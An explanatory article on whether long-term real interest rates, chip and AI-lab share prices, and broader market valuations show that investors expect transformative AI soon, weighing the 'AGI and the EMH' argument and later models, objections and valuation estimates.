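# Do stock market valuations show that investors expect transformative AI soon?

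## How share prices and interest rates could reflect expectations about AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that greatly speeds up economic growth or threatens human survival. Beliefs about when it will arrive, called timelines, differ widely even among people who study the question. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, cite a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070. The answers also changed with the wording of the question. Some people look to financial markets for a better forecast because investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money when they are wrong.

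AI companies' share prices seem the obvious place to start. In a September 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, estimated that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had risen by roughly 1,000% since January 2023.

Reading a price as a forecast relies on the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the claim that market prices already reflect the available information. Investors who know that a share is too cheap will buy it, which raises the price until the share is no longer too cheap. "AGI and the EMH", the January 2023 essay by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish behind much of the later debate, gives an example. According to the essay, the economist Armen Alchian noticed in 1954 that shares of lithium producers had jumped 461% after the announcement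 of hydrogen bomb tests, while shares of companies producing the other metals the bomb might have used had barely moved. He correctly concluded that the bomb used lithium.

The case for the hypothesis is weaker when events are decades away. A trader who spots a mispricing has to wait for others to see it too, and meanwhile the trade ties up money and can lose value. Halperin grants this in the podcast. Four years before a US presidential election, betting markets put hopeless candidates' chances far too high, because bets against them take so long to pay out. Still, investors in shares already have to think far ahead. Halperin roughly estimates that the average payment from the stock market is at least 10 or 20 years away.

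### Two ways into a share price

A share entitles its owner to a stream of future profits, which the company sooner or later pays out as dividends. Its price is the value of that stream today:

P = D₁/(1 + k) + D₂/(1 + k)² + D₃/(1 + k)³ + …

Here D₁ is the dividend that investors expect next year, D₂ is the dividend they expect the year after, and k is the discount rate, the yearly rate they use to convert future payments to their value today. The discount rate is the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) plus an extra return for bearing risk. If dividends grow at a steady rate g forever, the sum simplifies to P = D₁/(k − g).

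A share that will pay a $2 dividend next year, growing by 2% every year after that, is worth $40 at a discount rate of 7%. If news about AI leads investors to expect 3% growth instead, and nothing else changes, the price rises to $50. But if the same news also raises the discount rate to 8%, the price stays at $40. At 9% it falls to about $33, a loss of one-sixth, even though investors have become more optimistic about profits.

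The effect of AI news on the discount rate depends on who is expected to gain. If AI will make one company richer at the expense of its rivals, there is little reason for interest rates across the economy to change, and the company's share price follows its expected profits. If AI will make nearly everyone richer, expected profits and the discount rate rise together, and they have opposite effects on the price. A high share price therefore fits better with a belief in profitable AI companies than with a belief in transformative AI. Chow and his co-authors argue against using share prices at all to infer when transformative AI will arrive.

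The US Treasury sells inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments are fixed in real terms. Unlike share prices, their prices don't depend on expected profits, only on how investors discount the payments.

### Why the rich and the doomed save less

"AGI and the EMH" argues that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they expect it to bring great wealth or extinction. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to cut their spending today, so they save less and want to borrow more. The real interest rate then has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend.

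Companies' borrowing also pushes interest rates up. In the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin points to the money that technology firms are raising for data centres, including a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. The argument does not depend on this borrowing, because changes in saving alone would be enough to raise rates.

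Economists write the relationship as the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction set out separately, it reads:

r = ρ + δ + θg

The real interest rate is r, impatience (the preference for having things now rather than later) is ρ, the yearly risk of extinction is δ, and the growth rate of consumption is g. The parameter θ measures how much people dislike consumption that varies from year to year. It is the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending between now and later when interest rates change.

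The essay sets impatience at 1% and θ at 1. With no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3% if growth is 2% a year and 31% if growth is 30% a year, the benchmark that Chow and his co-authors use for transformative AI that goes well. In a later model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates settle at about 35% for the same 30% growth. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the essay's rate is about 8%.

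Adding the risk on like this works only when the risk is small. In the essay's own example, you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. At an interest rate of zero, you would gladly borrow $10, since you expect to repay only $5 on average. You would stop wanting the loan only when you had to repay $20, an interest rate of 100%.

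Uncertainty about growth, by contrast, lowers the real interest rate, because people who do not know whether they will be rich or poor save as a precaution. Under standard assumptions, the reduction is ½θ² times the variance of growth. This is tiny in normal times, but it would be two percentage points if θ were 1 and growth had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is perhaps not outlandish if AI might lead to anything from stagnation to explosive growth. A catastrophe that people expect to survive would also lower the rate, because they will want savings afterwards, so the argument about extinction applies only if no one survives.

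### Extinction and abundance look alike

A high real interest rate would not reveal which future investors expected. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) explains why with a more general form of the present-value formula. For each possible future, the formula multiplies what the asset pays by how much an extra dollar would be worth to people then, seen from today. The asset's price is the average of these products, weighted by how likely each future is. For a bond that safely pays one dollar, the price is just the average worth of a future dollar, and different expectations about the future can produce the same average.

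A dollar would be worth nothing after extinction, because nobody would be left to spend it, or in a world where everyone already had all they could want. If investors come to believe there is a 10% chance of either outcome before a 30-year bond pays out, the bond's price falls by 10% and its yield rises by about a third of a percentage point. The effect is the same however that 10% is divided between the two outcomes.

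Comparing two assets that pay on the same date doesn't help either, because both lose the same 10% and the ratio of their prices doesn't change. An odd consequence for AI shares is that profits earned in a world of limitless abundance add nothing to their price today. Growth of 30% a year would not bring limitless abundance, so profits earned with such growth would still add something to the price, though heavily discounted.

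In the essay's numerical model, raising the chance that transformative AI is fatal from 0% to 100% increases the predicted 30-year real interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

### What rates implied at the start of 2023

Actual rates were far below those levels. The 30-year US real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, having averaged 0.7% over the year and been below zero in March. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. A 100-year Austrian bond yielded less than 3%, even though it had no inflation protection, which should have raised its yield. In the paper's data, real rates had never gone above 5%.

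In the model linking these numbers to AI timelines, the economy grows at 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. Then there is a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. The baseline for the arrival date came from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which amounts to a 45% chance by 2043.

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
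|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The argument rests mainly on the table's bottom rows, which show that rates should have been far outside anything on record if bond investors had put even odds on transformative AI within five or ten years. The top rows are much less useful. With no transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8%, but Treasuries actually paid 1.6%. That error is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The paper attributes the error to the model's simplicity and recommends looking at the differences between rows instead. That's reasonable, but nobody can observe what the rate would have been without AI, so investors could have expected transformative AI with a modest probability that the model is too inaccurate to detect.

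The maturity of the bond also matters. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with AGI (artificial general intelligence) in the next 20 years. A one-year rate covers only one of those years, so the relevant figure is the 30-year rate of 1.6%, which the paper also gives.

Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, as the prices implied, or markets were badly wrong. They leaned towards the first conclusion. If real rates were going to rise by three percentage points, they estimated, investors could easily make $1 trillion by betting against US Treasury bonds. Anyone convinced that transformative AI was coming soon could also borrow cheaply and spend the money now, for instance on AI safety research.

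A third possible explanation for low rates is that investors did expect transformative AI, but the Ramsey rule wrongly describes how they would respond. The essay touches on this when it mentions the economist Eugene Fama's "joint hypothesis problem", which is that any test of whether prices are right also tests the theory used to determine the right price.

One reader commented on the essay that traders had not assigned any probability to transformative AI, so prices could not reflect their views on it. Other readers found it hard to believe that investors would pass up so much profit. I think the first reader has a point about 2023, since Halperin himself said in the podcast that very few people in finance were considering these questions two or three years earlier. By 2025, at least one hedge fund, with a reported $1.5 billion, was trading on its views about them.

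### Do real rates follow growth?

All this depends on real rates rising with expected growth in practice. Earlier research had found the link weak or even negative. In a November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues attribute this to poor measurement. Most studies, they say, took ordinary bond yields and subtracted an estimate of expected inflation based on past inflation.

They used two better measures. One was the yield on inflation-linked bonds, available for 14 countries. The other was the ordinary ten-year yield minus the inflation that professional forecasters expected in surveys covering 89 countries over about 30 years. They adjusted both for default risk, then compared them with the same forecasters' expectations of growth over ten years.

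Where expected growth was one percentage point higher, real rates were 0.60 to 0.65 points higher on the first measure and 0.19 points higher on the second. The paper gives more weight to estimates from changes over time, which range from roughly 0.2 to 1 and average 0.53. A one-point rise in expected growth therefore went with about half the increase in real rates that the essay's calibration implies. If the 0.53 average held for a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30%, real rates would rise by about 15 points instead of 28, which would still be obvious.

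Extrapolating from these results to transformative AI is a very long stretch, however. To reduce noise, the paper excludes cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so its sample contains nothing close to that. The paper reports that when those cases are included, the estimates keep their sign and mostly stay significant. Expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in the changes in real rates. As evidence of cause and effect, the paper reports that announcements of new patents raise both future growth and real rates, but the section on it gives that result in one sentence, without estimates, followed by the note "In progress".

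There is no comparable data for extinction risk. The closest evidence comes from individuals in Malawi, who saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment lengthened people's lives. This supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but it doesn't show what happens to interest rates when everybody expects that at once.

By December 2024 the paper was titled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and its abstract had narrowed from asset prices in general to real rates. The 2026 version keeps the central claim, which Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, summarise as being that rapid growth or existential risk would each raise long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi, in their July 2026 revision, describe the paper's cross-country result as a positive correlation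 of medium-term real rates with both expected and realised growth.

They also mention an appendix on models in which faster growth leaves real rates flat or lowers them. The 2023 draft discussed several of these cases in its main text. In one, people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, so a boom that raises everyone's consumption equally gives nobody a reason to save less. In another, growth takes the form of new goods. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a related doubt, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having more of what they already buy makes an extra dollar matter less to people, but a treatment that adds decades of healthy life might make it matter more, and people who expected such a treatment would have good reason to save for it.

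## Why share prices may say little about timelines, and the replies

In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, published alongside "AGI and the EMH", Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explained why they had left share prices out of their analysis. They thought it "simply futile" to infer investors' expectations about AI from share prices, for four reasons. Extinction would make shares worthless, AI companies might not keep the profits from transformative AI, the company that built it might not be publicly traded, and investors might discount future profits more heavily. In their November 2023 paper, they repeated all four objections but called the exercise only "challenging".

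### Extinction, and profits that go to someone else

The three economists start with the risk of extinction. Suppose investors are certain that AI will either double a company's profits or kill everyone, with even odds. Leaving discounting aside, the company is worth the same as before, so its share price would not move even though every investor was sure that transformative AI was coming.

Few investors seem to make this calculation. In September 2026, after insiders at the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could destroy humanity, Peck (2026, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*) asked an S&P analyst whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. The analyst said "No." Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help AI companies, since businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. A handful of interviews is weak evidence,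 but if these views are typical, extinction risk isn't lowering AI share prices much, and we can't infer from them how likely investors think extinction is.

Even if AI goes well, shareholders might not get the profits. When the appendix came out, OpenAI had committed to capping its profits, and other labs could have signed a "Windfall Clause", a promise to give away profits above some threshold. A government might also nationalise a company that developed transformative AI. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some investors now fear a milder version of this, in which talk of doom leads the White House to take a stake and dilute theirs.

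Halperin has since added competition to the list. He calls stocks "a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things" in Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), a Fortune article from September. He suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could end up like the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, which make money but are much less profitable than Google or Apple. The dot-com boom is a precedent. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* points out that the internet has in many ways exceeded the optimistic forecasts of the 1990s, yet many of that decade's favourite shares did badly.

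Competition between labs is less of a problem for their suppliers, because both labs need chips whichever of them wins. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it reported in August 2026 was $96 billion, up 106% from a year earlier.

### Labs without a share price

OpenAI was a private company in 2023, so investors could have been sure that it would build transformative AI within a year without any share index showing it. One reader of the appendix, Ben West, replied that Microsoft's share price ought to reflect some of that confidence, because Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. According to rumours, Microsoft could receive at most $105 billion from the deal. Microsoft was trading at about ten times its revenue, so West estimated that the deal could add $1 trillion, or 60%, to the company's value.

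Halperin pointed out that the multiple applies to one year's revenue. If the $105 billion arrived evenly over ten years, the same method would add only about 6%. When Microsoft announced the investment, its shares rose by about 1%, which is within their normal daily variation. West thought investors had probably seen the deal coming, but still found it hard to believe from the share price that they expected large benefits within a year.

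The two leading labs were still private in September 2026, though investors expected Anthropic to list its shares soon. A listing would weaken this objection, since anyone could then see what investors thought a leading lab was worth. The other objections would still apply to that price. Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, has long been listed, but its share price also depends on its other businesses.

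Matthew Barnett, whose use of share prices the appendix had criticised, replied in an October 2023 comment that chipmakers' share prices could still reflect investors' expectations about AI. He "weakly" agreed with nearly all of Chow and colleagues' arguments but thought their conclusion went too far. He wrote that most chipmakers are publicly traded, that private competitors can't easily displace them, and that they have largely gained whenever investors expected demand for computer hardware to rise. If investors expected a private lab to succeed, he argued, they should also expect it to buy a lot of chips.

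### How faster growth can lower share prices

The last objection is that expectations of transformative AI might push shares down. The formula P = D/(k − g) and the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + θg, are enough to work out when this happens. Leave out extinction and the extra return for risk, so that the discount rate k is just the real interest rate r, and assume that dividends grow as fast as the economy. Write E for the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is 1/θ. The price-dividend ratio (a share's price divided by its yearly dividend) is then:

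P/D = 1/(ρ + (1/E − 1) × g)

If E is 1, the effects of growth on dividends and on the interest rate cancel out. With impatience (ρ) of 2%, the results are:

| Elasticity (E) | Real interest rate at 2% growth | Real interest rate at 5% growth | Price-dividend ratio at 2% growth | Price-dividend ratio at 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 12% | 25 | 14 |
| 1 | 4% | 7% | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 3.3% | 5.3% | 75 | 300 |

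The elasticity is low in the top row, so the interest rate rises by more than growth does and share prices fall by more than 40%. In the bottom row, the same rise in growth quadruples them. At 6% growth, the formula gives no finite price in the bottom row, because the interest rate no longer exceeds the growth rate and the sum of discounted dividends is infinite. The formula therefore can't be used for permanent growth of 30% at that elasticity.

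Higher growth therefore lowers share prices when the elasticity is below one. The appendix reverses this condition, with prices falling when the elasticity is above one. The November 2023 paper repeats the mistake but then gives an example that contradicts it. The example uses an elasticity of 0.1, which Best and colleagues estimated from mortgage borrowers' behaviour. Chow and colleagues correctly conclude that shares would then fall strongly on news of higher growth. But an elasticity that low is hard to believe for the economy as a whole, because the formula above would then give a real interest rate of 22% with ordinary growth of 2%.

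Economists disagree about the right value. Macroeconomists often assume it is below one, while those who study asset prices typically assume it is above one. The interest-rate model in "AGI and the EMH" sets it to one, so in that model faster growth would not change the price-dividend ratio.

The historical evidence is closest to the middle row. Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, used professional forecasts and option prices to split changes in long-term real rates since 1990 into a part due to growth expectations, a part due to uncertainty, and a remainder. Yearly share returns had a small, statistically insignificant relation to the growth part. The remainder explained about 80% of the differences between G7 countries in how share valuations had changed. The changes in expected growth were small compared with what transformative AI would bring, so the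 two effects might not cancel as closely again.

Two of the formula's simplifications matter for AI. First, it leaves out the equity premium, the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. Investors in that model discount shares much more heavily even though bond yields fall, so this objection to using share prices as evidence could be right even if the argument from interest rates is wrong.

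The other simplification is that dividends keep pace with the economy. If AI moved income from workers to shareholders, dividends would grow faster than the economy for a while, and shares could rise even with a low elasticity. Gormsen and Lazarus cite an estimate that unexpected increases in profits' share of income produced about 40% of the return on US shares since 1989.

### Comparing chip shares with the market

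Barnett accepted that nobody could say whether transformative AI would raise or lower share prices in general. He proposed comparing chip shares with the rest of the market, since chipmakers would probably gain more than the average company if investors began to expect very fast growth.

Comparing chip shares with other shares removes most of the discount-rate problem. If a higher discount rate halves the value of all future profits, and expected chip profits triple, then chip shares rise by half while other shares lose half their value. The ratio between them triples, matching the rise in expected chip profits. Extinction risk also cancels out of the ratio, by the reasoning that Andrews and Farboodi apply to any two assets that pay on the same date. It cancels only approximately if chipmakers' profits lie further in the future than other companies' profits.

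The remainder measures how much investors expect chipmakers to earn compared with everyone else. Those expectations could be high because investors expect transformative AI, or just a few years of heavy spending on data centres. Barnett noted that Nvidia had risen by about 161% in under a year, roughly the total long-run return promised in the essay for a bet on rising interest rates. The rise shows that Nvidia was an excellent investment, but it isn't evidence that buyers expected growth of 30% a year.

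There is also no record of what chip shares would be worth without such expectations. A reader on the forum LessWrong noted that Nvidia was worth $400 billion, but that nobody could tell how much of this came from hopes of an AI boom.

### Companies that AI may replace

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* suggests a wider comparison. If investors expect AGI, companies that own it or supply what it needs should be expensive, and companies whose work it would replace should be cheap.

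Such a gap opened in early 2026. The Economist, as quoted by the Kent Clark Center, reported that the S&P 500 index of large US companies was almost exactly where it had ended 2025, while software shares had fallen a third from the previous year's peak. IBM lost 13% on 23 February alone. *Divergent*, a newsletter from the asset manager Robeco, lists sharp falls in financial services, commercial property brokers, freight logistics and data providers, all on fears that AI would disrupt them.

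Some of the fear came from new tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and some from an essay by Citrini Research, written as if from June 2028, in which AI replaces white-collar workers and consumer spending collapses. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March that the episode was a remarkable sign of how forward-looking markets are, though he doubted the essay's economics, since somebody has to receive the income from everything that AI produces. But the episode may instead show that investors had not thought the matter through. If they had, a piece of fiction that Citrini itself called a scenario rather than a forecast should not have moved prices much.

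The falls are better evidence than rising chip shares in one respect, because general enthusiasm for technology can't explain them. Investors came to think that AI would take business from existing companies. But AI can ruin a software company without making the economy grow faster. An index that stays flat while some of its shares rise and others fall suggests that investors expected AI to shift profits between companies more than to increase total profits.

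A productivity boom might not hurt companies with large office staffs, since they would also save on wages. The Kent Clark Center asked its panel of finance experts whether an AI-driven boom in services productivity over the next five years would substantially reduce the valuations of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed and 29% disagreed. Anil Kashyap, an economist at the centre, thought that large organisations would respond far more slowly than Citrini had imagined. If experts are unsure which way these shares should move in a boom, a fall in their price is weak evidence that investors expect one.

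### What shares did after AI news

Another approach is to watch how shares react when AI turns out better than expected. Over the first weekend of September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's new model, Astra, was AGI. When US markets reopened on the Tuesday, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15% and shares in SoftBank, an investment group, rose by 2%, while Nvidia's fell by 2%.

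Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put it back in front of its competitors after about a year, and that traders had sold Nvidia to raise money for buying shares like CoreWeave. If he is right, investors were responding to which lab was ahead and needn't have changed their timelines. There had also been doubts about CoreWeave's debts for months, so good news for a major customer could raise its share price sharply just by making default less likely.

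Price moves on a single day have other weaknesses as evidence. Prices respond only to the part of the news that investors didn't expect, as with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and other news arrives around the same time. A week before the Astra rally, for example, an Nvidia board member had filed to sell up to $1 billion of shares.

Averaging over many releases helps with the second problem. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. They separated the 17 releases around which the median forecast for the arrival of AGI on the prediction site Metaculus had moved earlier from the 13 around which it had moved later, then compared share prices around each group with prices around randomly chosen dates. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia moved unusually after either kind of release, although bond yields fell around those where the forecast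 had moved earlier. The only significant differences in share prices were brief and came well before the releases.

This fits with the idea that higher expected profits and heavier discounting cancel out, at least for the S&P 500. It also fits with investors learning nothing new from the releases. Nvidia's share price is also so volatile that 30 releases might be too few to detect a modest effect.

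### Would believers in short timelines move prices?

All these comparisons assume that investors who expect transformative AI soon would trade on that belief, and that their trades would move prices. One argument against this uses the example of an asset that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. By then its owner would be either dead or so rich that $100 makes no difference. Since nobody would want to be the last owner, investors shouldn't pay much for it earlier either, unless they hope to sell it to someone who hasn't thought of this.

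A bet on rising interest rates can pay out sooner, but only if rates rise while the money is still useful. That requires a great many other people to come to expect transformative AI and save less, because a few rich believers can't spend enough to affect rates across the world. The payoff therefore depends partly on when ordinary savers change their minds.

The argument is strongest if AI leads to extinction or limitless abundance. After ten years of 30% growth, people would consume about 14 times as much. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion as consumption rises (an elasticity of one), that dollar would still be worth about a fourteenth of what it is now. A bet that paid out only then would have to return about 14 times the stake to be worth making, but one that paid out just before the boom would not need to return that much.

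Some believers would also value money more if transformative AI came soon. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' appendix argued that people who donate to influence how AI develops should buy AI shares even if the shares are fairly priced, because their donations would do the most good if timelines were short.

Having to wait for a return is less of a problem with shares than with bets on interest rates, because share prices can rise with each improvement in AI. Investors who bought Nvidia in 2022 did not have to wait for transformative AI to make money.

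Believers may have too little money to move prices, however. The hedge fund that was trading on its views about AI in 2025, with a reported $1.5 billion, could not have bought half of 1% of Nvidia even when Nvidia was worth $400 billion. Believers with a trillion dollars could still buy only a small fraction of the world's chip, cloud and AI companies, and as they pushed prices up, sceptical investors would sell to them. Prices can jump without much trading when all investors learn the same thing at once, but only if they agree on what it means. A minority that is right does grow richer and gain influence over prices with time, though perhaps not quickly enough if timelines are short.

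If this is right, low prices show that most money belongs to people who don't expect transformative AI soon. Prices would still reflect what investors expect, but those expectations would be a poorer guide to when transformative AI will arrive.

A LessWrong commenter on the appendix, who admitted to knowing little about finance, thought that traders would correct some prices better than others. Fund managers earn money by picking shares that beat others, so relative share prices should be fairly accurate, but nobody pays them to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% and to tell clients to spend their savings accordingly. The argument supports Barnett's preference for comparing shares with one another. But many traders make a living by forecasting interest rates over months or a few years, and they would have a strong reason to act if they thought AI was about to push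 rates up. The commenter's point therefore applies mainly to a small risk of extinction decades from now, which doesn't affect fund managers' results this year.

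## What today's valuations have been taken to imply

Despite these objections, people have drawn different conclusions from AI companies' valuations. Some think investors expect a profitable but ordinary technology, while others think investors see a real chance of very fast growth. Investors might also be buying AI shares as insurance against losing their own income to AI, or the shares might be overpriced.

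Much of the argument is about Nvidia. On 23 November 2026 it was worth about $4 trillion (Hong 2026, *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*), over $1 trillion less than Apple (Mawson 2026, *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket*). It made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about twice as much as a year earlier (Xinhua 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). At that rate it would make about $261 billion a year, and its market value was roughly 15 times that.

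Nvidia's $4 trillion valuation is modest relative to its profits, given that they have just doubled. If Nvidia paid out all its profits and investors discounted them at 10% a year, profits would have to grow by only 3.5% a year forever to justify that valuation (using the formula P = D₁/(k − g)). Investors who expect much faster growth must think it will end soon, or else discount future profits at a much higher rate.

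For the US market as a whole, Wachter and Wachter (2026) give a price-dividend ratio of about 94 for the S&P 500 in May 2026 in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. This isn't comparable with Nvidia's 15, because companies pay out only part of their profits as dividends. By late November the index had fallen into a correction, usually defined as a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak (AsiaOne, *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade*, 2026). It closed at 7,297 on 4 December (The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, 2026).

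Nvidia was worth only about $3 trillion on the Friday before 23 November. It gained almost $1 trillion on the Monday because its board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive less than two weeks earlier. Any estimate of AI timelines based on Nvidia's value would have changed by a third over that weekend, although AI itself had not changed.

### A profitable but ordinary technology

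*Finance and AI timelines*, an April 2025 post on LessWrong, concluded that investors expected AI to be no more "transformative" than the search engine. Nvidia was worth $2.5 trillion at the time. The post interpreted that price as a bet that AI would sustain demand for Nvidia's chips and would not learn to design them itself. Nvidia designs chips but pays other companies to make them, so the post argued that AGI would make it worthless and that investors who expected AGI soon would not have valued it so highly.

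Barnett, by contrast, took high chip prices as a possible sign that investors expected a lot from AI. The disagreement is about whether an AI that can design chips would hurt or help Nvidia. Nvidia could use such an AI too, and a rival with a good design would still need a factory with room for its orders.

Even if AGI would ruin Nvidia, the company's profit growth has since weakened the argument. The $2.5 trillion was about 19 years of profits at the rate Nvidia reached that autumn, while the $4 trillion of November 2026 was only 15. Nvidia expected its revenue to grow by another 12% in the next quarter, to $130 billion. If profits kept growing at that pace, they would add up to $4 trillion in about four and a half years, or five if investors discounted them at 10% a year. An investor who expected AGI to make Nvidia worthless in 2032 could therefore have found the price fair, though five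 more years of such growth would be extraordinary.

The post's other argument compares three AI labs. OpenAI was worth $260 billion, Anthropic $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence, which promised to sell nothing before it had built superintelligence, $32 billion. The author suggested that all three had a similar chance of reaching AGI, and that OpenAI was worth more because it might become another Meta or Alphabet. On that view, the chance of AGI was worth at most $32 billion to a lab's investors. The author valued AGI at tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars. Even if it were worth only $10 trillion, a $32 billion valuation would imply a 0.3% chance of reaching it, before any discounting.

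But investors may have thought Safe Superintelligence was less likely to succeed than its larger rivals, or doubted that they would be allowed to keep the profits. Few people set the price of a private company, and people who think the price is too high usually can't bet against the company.

The post also forecast that within 12 to 18 months investors would force AI companies to put profits ahead of the race to AGI. Spending on data centres shows little sign of this. The author had doubted a scenario in which such spending reached half a trillion dollars a year by spring 2026, but five companies alone were planning to spend $755 billion that year.

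In November 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts estimated how much AI could be worth as an ordinary but successful technology (Lichtenberg 2025, *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*). If AI raised US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, they estimated, the resulting income for owners of capital would be worth $8 trillion today, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. AI-related companies had gained over $19 trillion in value since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

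These figures suggest that investors expected an outcome close to the best that Goldman considered plausible, or an even better one. The comparison is rough, because companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet have also gained value from businesses largely unrelated to AI. They also sell worldwide, while the $8 trillion covers only the US economy. But Goldman found that chip companies and private AI labs, whose gains are easier to attribute to AI, had together gained more than $8 trillion.

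Goldman concluded that valuations were high but not at "bubble levels", which is more reassuring than its own numbers are. It earns money from trading shares and helping companies sell them, so it has a commercial interest in keeping investors confident.

### A real chance of very fast growth

Jessica Wachter, an economist at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at Point72, are more willing to believe that something dramatic is under way. Point72 is an investment firm that could gain or lose from how people value AI shares. The Wachters say their paper doesn't necessarily represent the firm's views.

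The paper begins with capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, or 2.4% of US GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecoms boom in the late 1990s. The paper's estimate for 2027 is $1,090 billion.

In their model, a company buys equipment until another dollar's worth would earn only the return its investors require. If AI equipment becomes more productive, companies want to own proportionally more of it. The size of a surge in spending therefore indicates how much more productive managers think the equipment has become.

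The model assumes that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so spending $155 billion a year would maintain a stock worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the five companies would spend $2,452 billion, partly to enlarge that stock and partly to replace what wears out. If productivity jumps by a factor J, and companies enlarge the stock in the first year, then:

620 × (0.25 + (J − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × J) = 2,452

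This gives a J of about 2.7. But the companies had spent only a quarter of the $2,452 billion by the end of 2025, and none had issued formal guidance for 2027. If spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, J would be about 2.4.

The paper then assumes a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. Neither investment nor share prices provide this number. The authors chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and they cite the wide spread of published forecasts about AGI in support. This produces three scenarios:

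| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed chance | GDP added by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The added GDP comes on top of ordinary growth. The scenarios are less extreme than their names sound, since even the "singularity" adds only about 8% a year on average from 2024 to 2030, far less than the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI.

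The authors use share prices only for the years after 2030. The S&P 500's price-dividend ratio of 94 means dividends are about 1% of the price. They add an assumed equity premium of 5% to the 2.7% yield on 30-year TIPS to get a discount rate of about 8%. By the earlier formula, dividends must grow by about 7% a year. A 2.7-fold jump adds 170%, so a yearly chance of about 4% of such a jump would produce average growth of 7%.

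The 4% estimate is probably too high even if everything else in the model is right. It attributes all the growth in the S&P 500's dividends to AI, though dividends were growing long before the AI boom. It also leaves out share buybacks, another way companies return money to shareholders. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion in the quarter to October, while its next quarterly dividend will cost only about $6 billion. If buybacks raised the market's total payout to 2.5% of the price, and payouts would have grown by 2% a year without AI, the yearly chance of a jump would be about 2%.

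The 4% estimate also depends on the assumed discount rate. The paper's own model of interest rates sets the elasticity of intertemporal substitution to one, so the ratio of share prices to payouts is 49.5 whatever the chance of a jump, and that chance could not be inferred from valuations. The 4% estimate instead assumes a fixed required return, which might hold if investors around the world were willing to supply money at a set rate.

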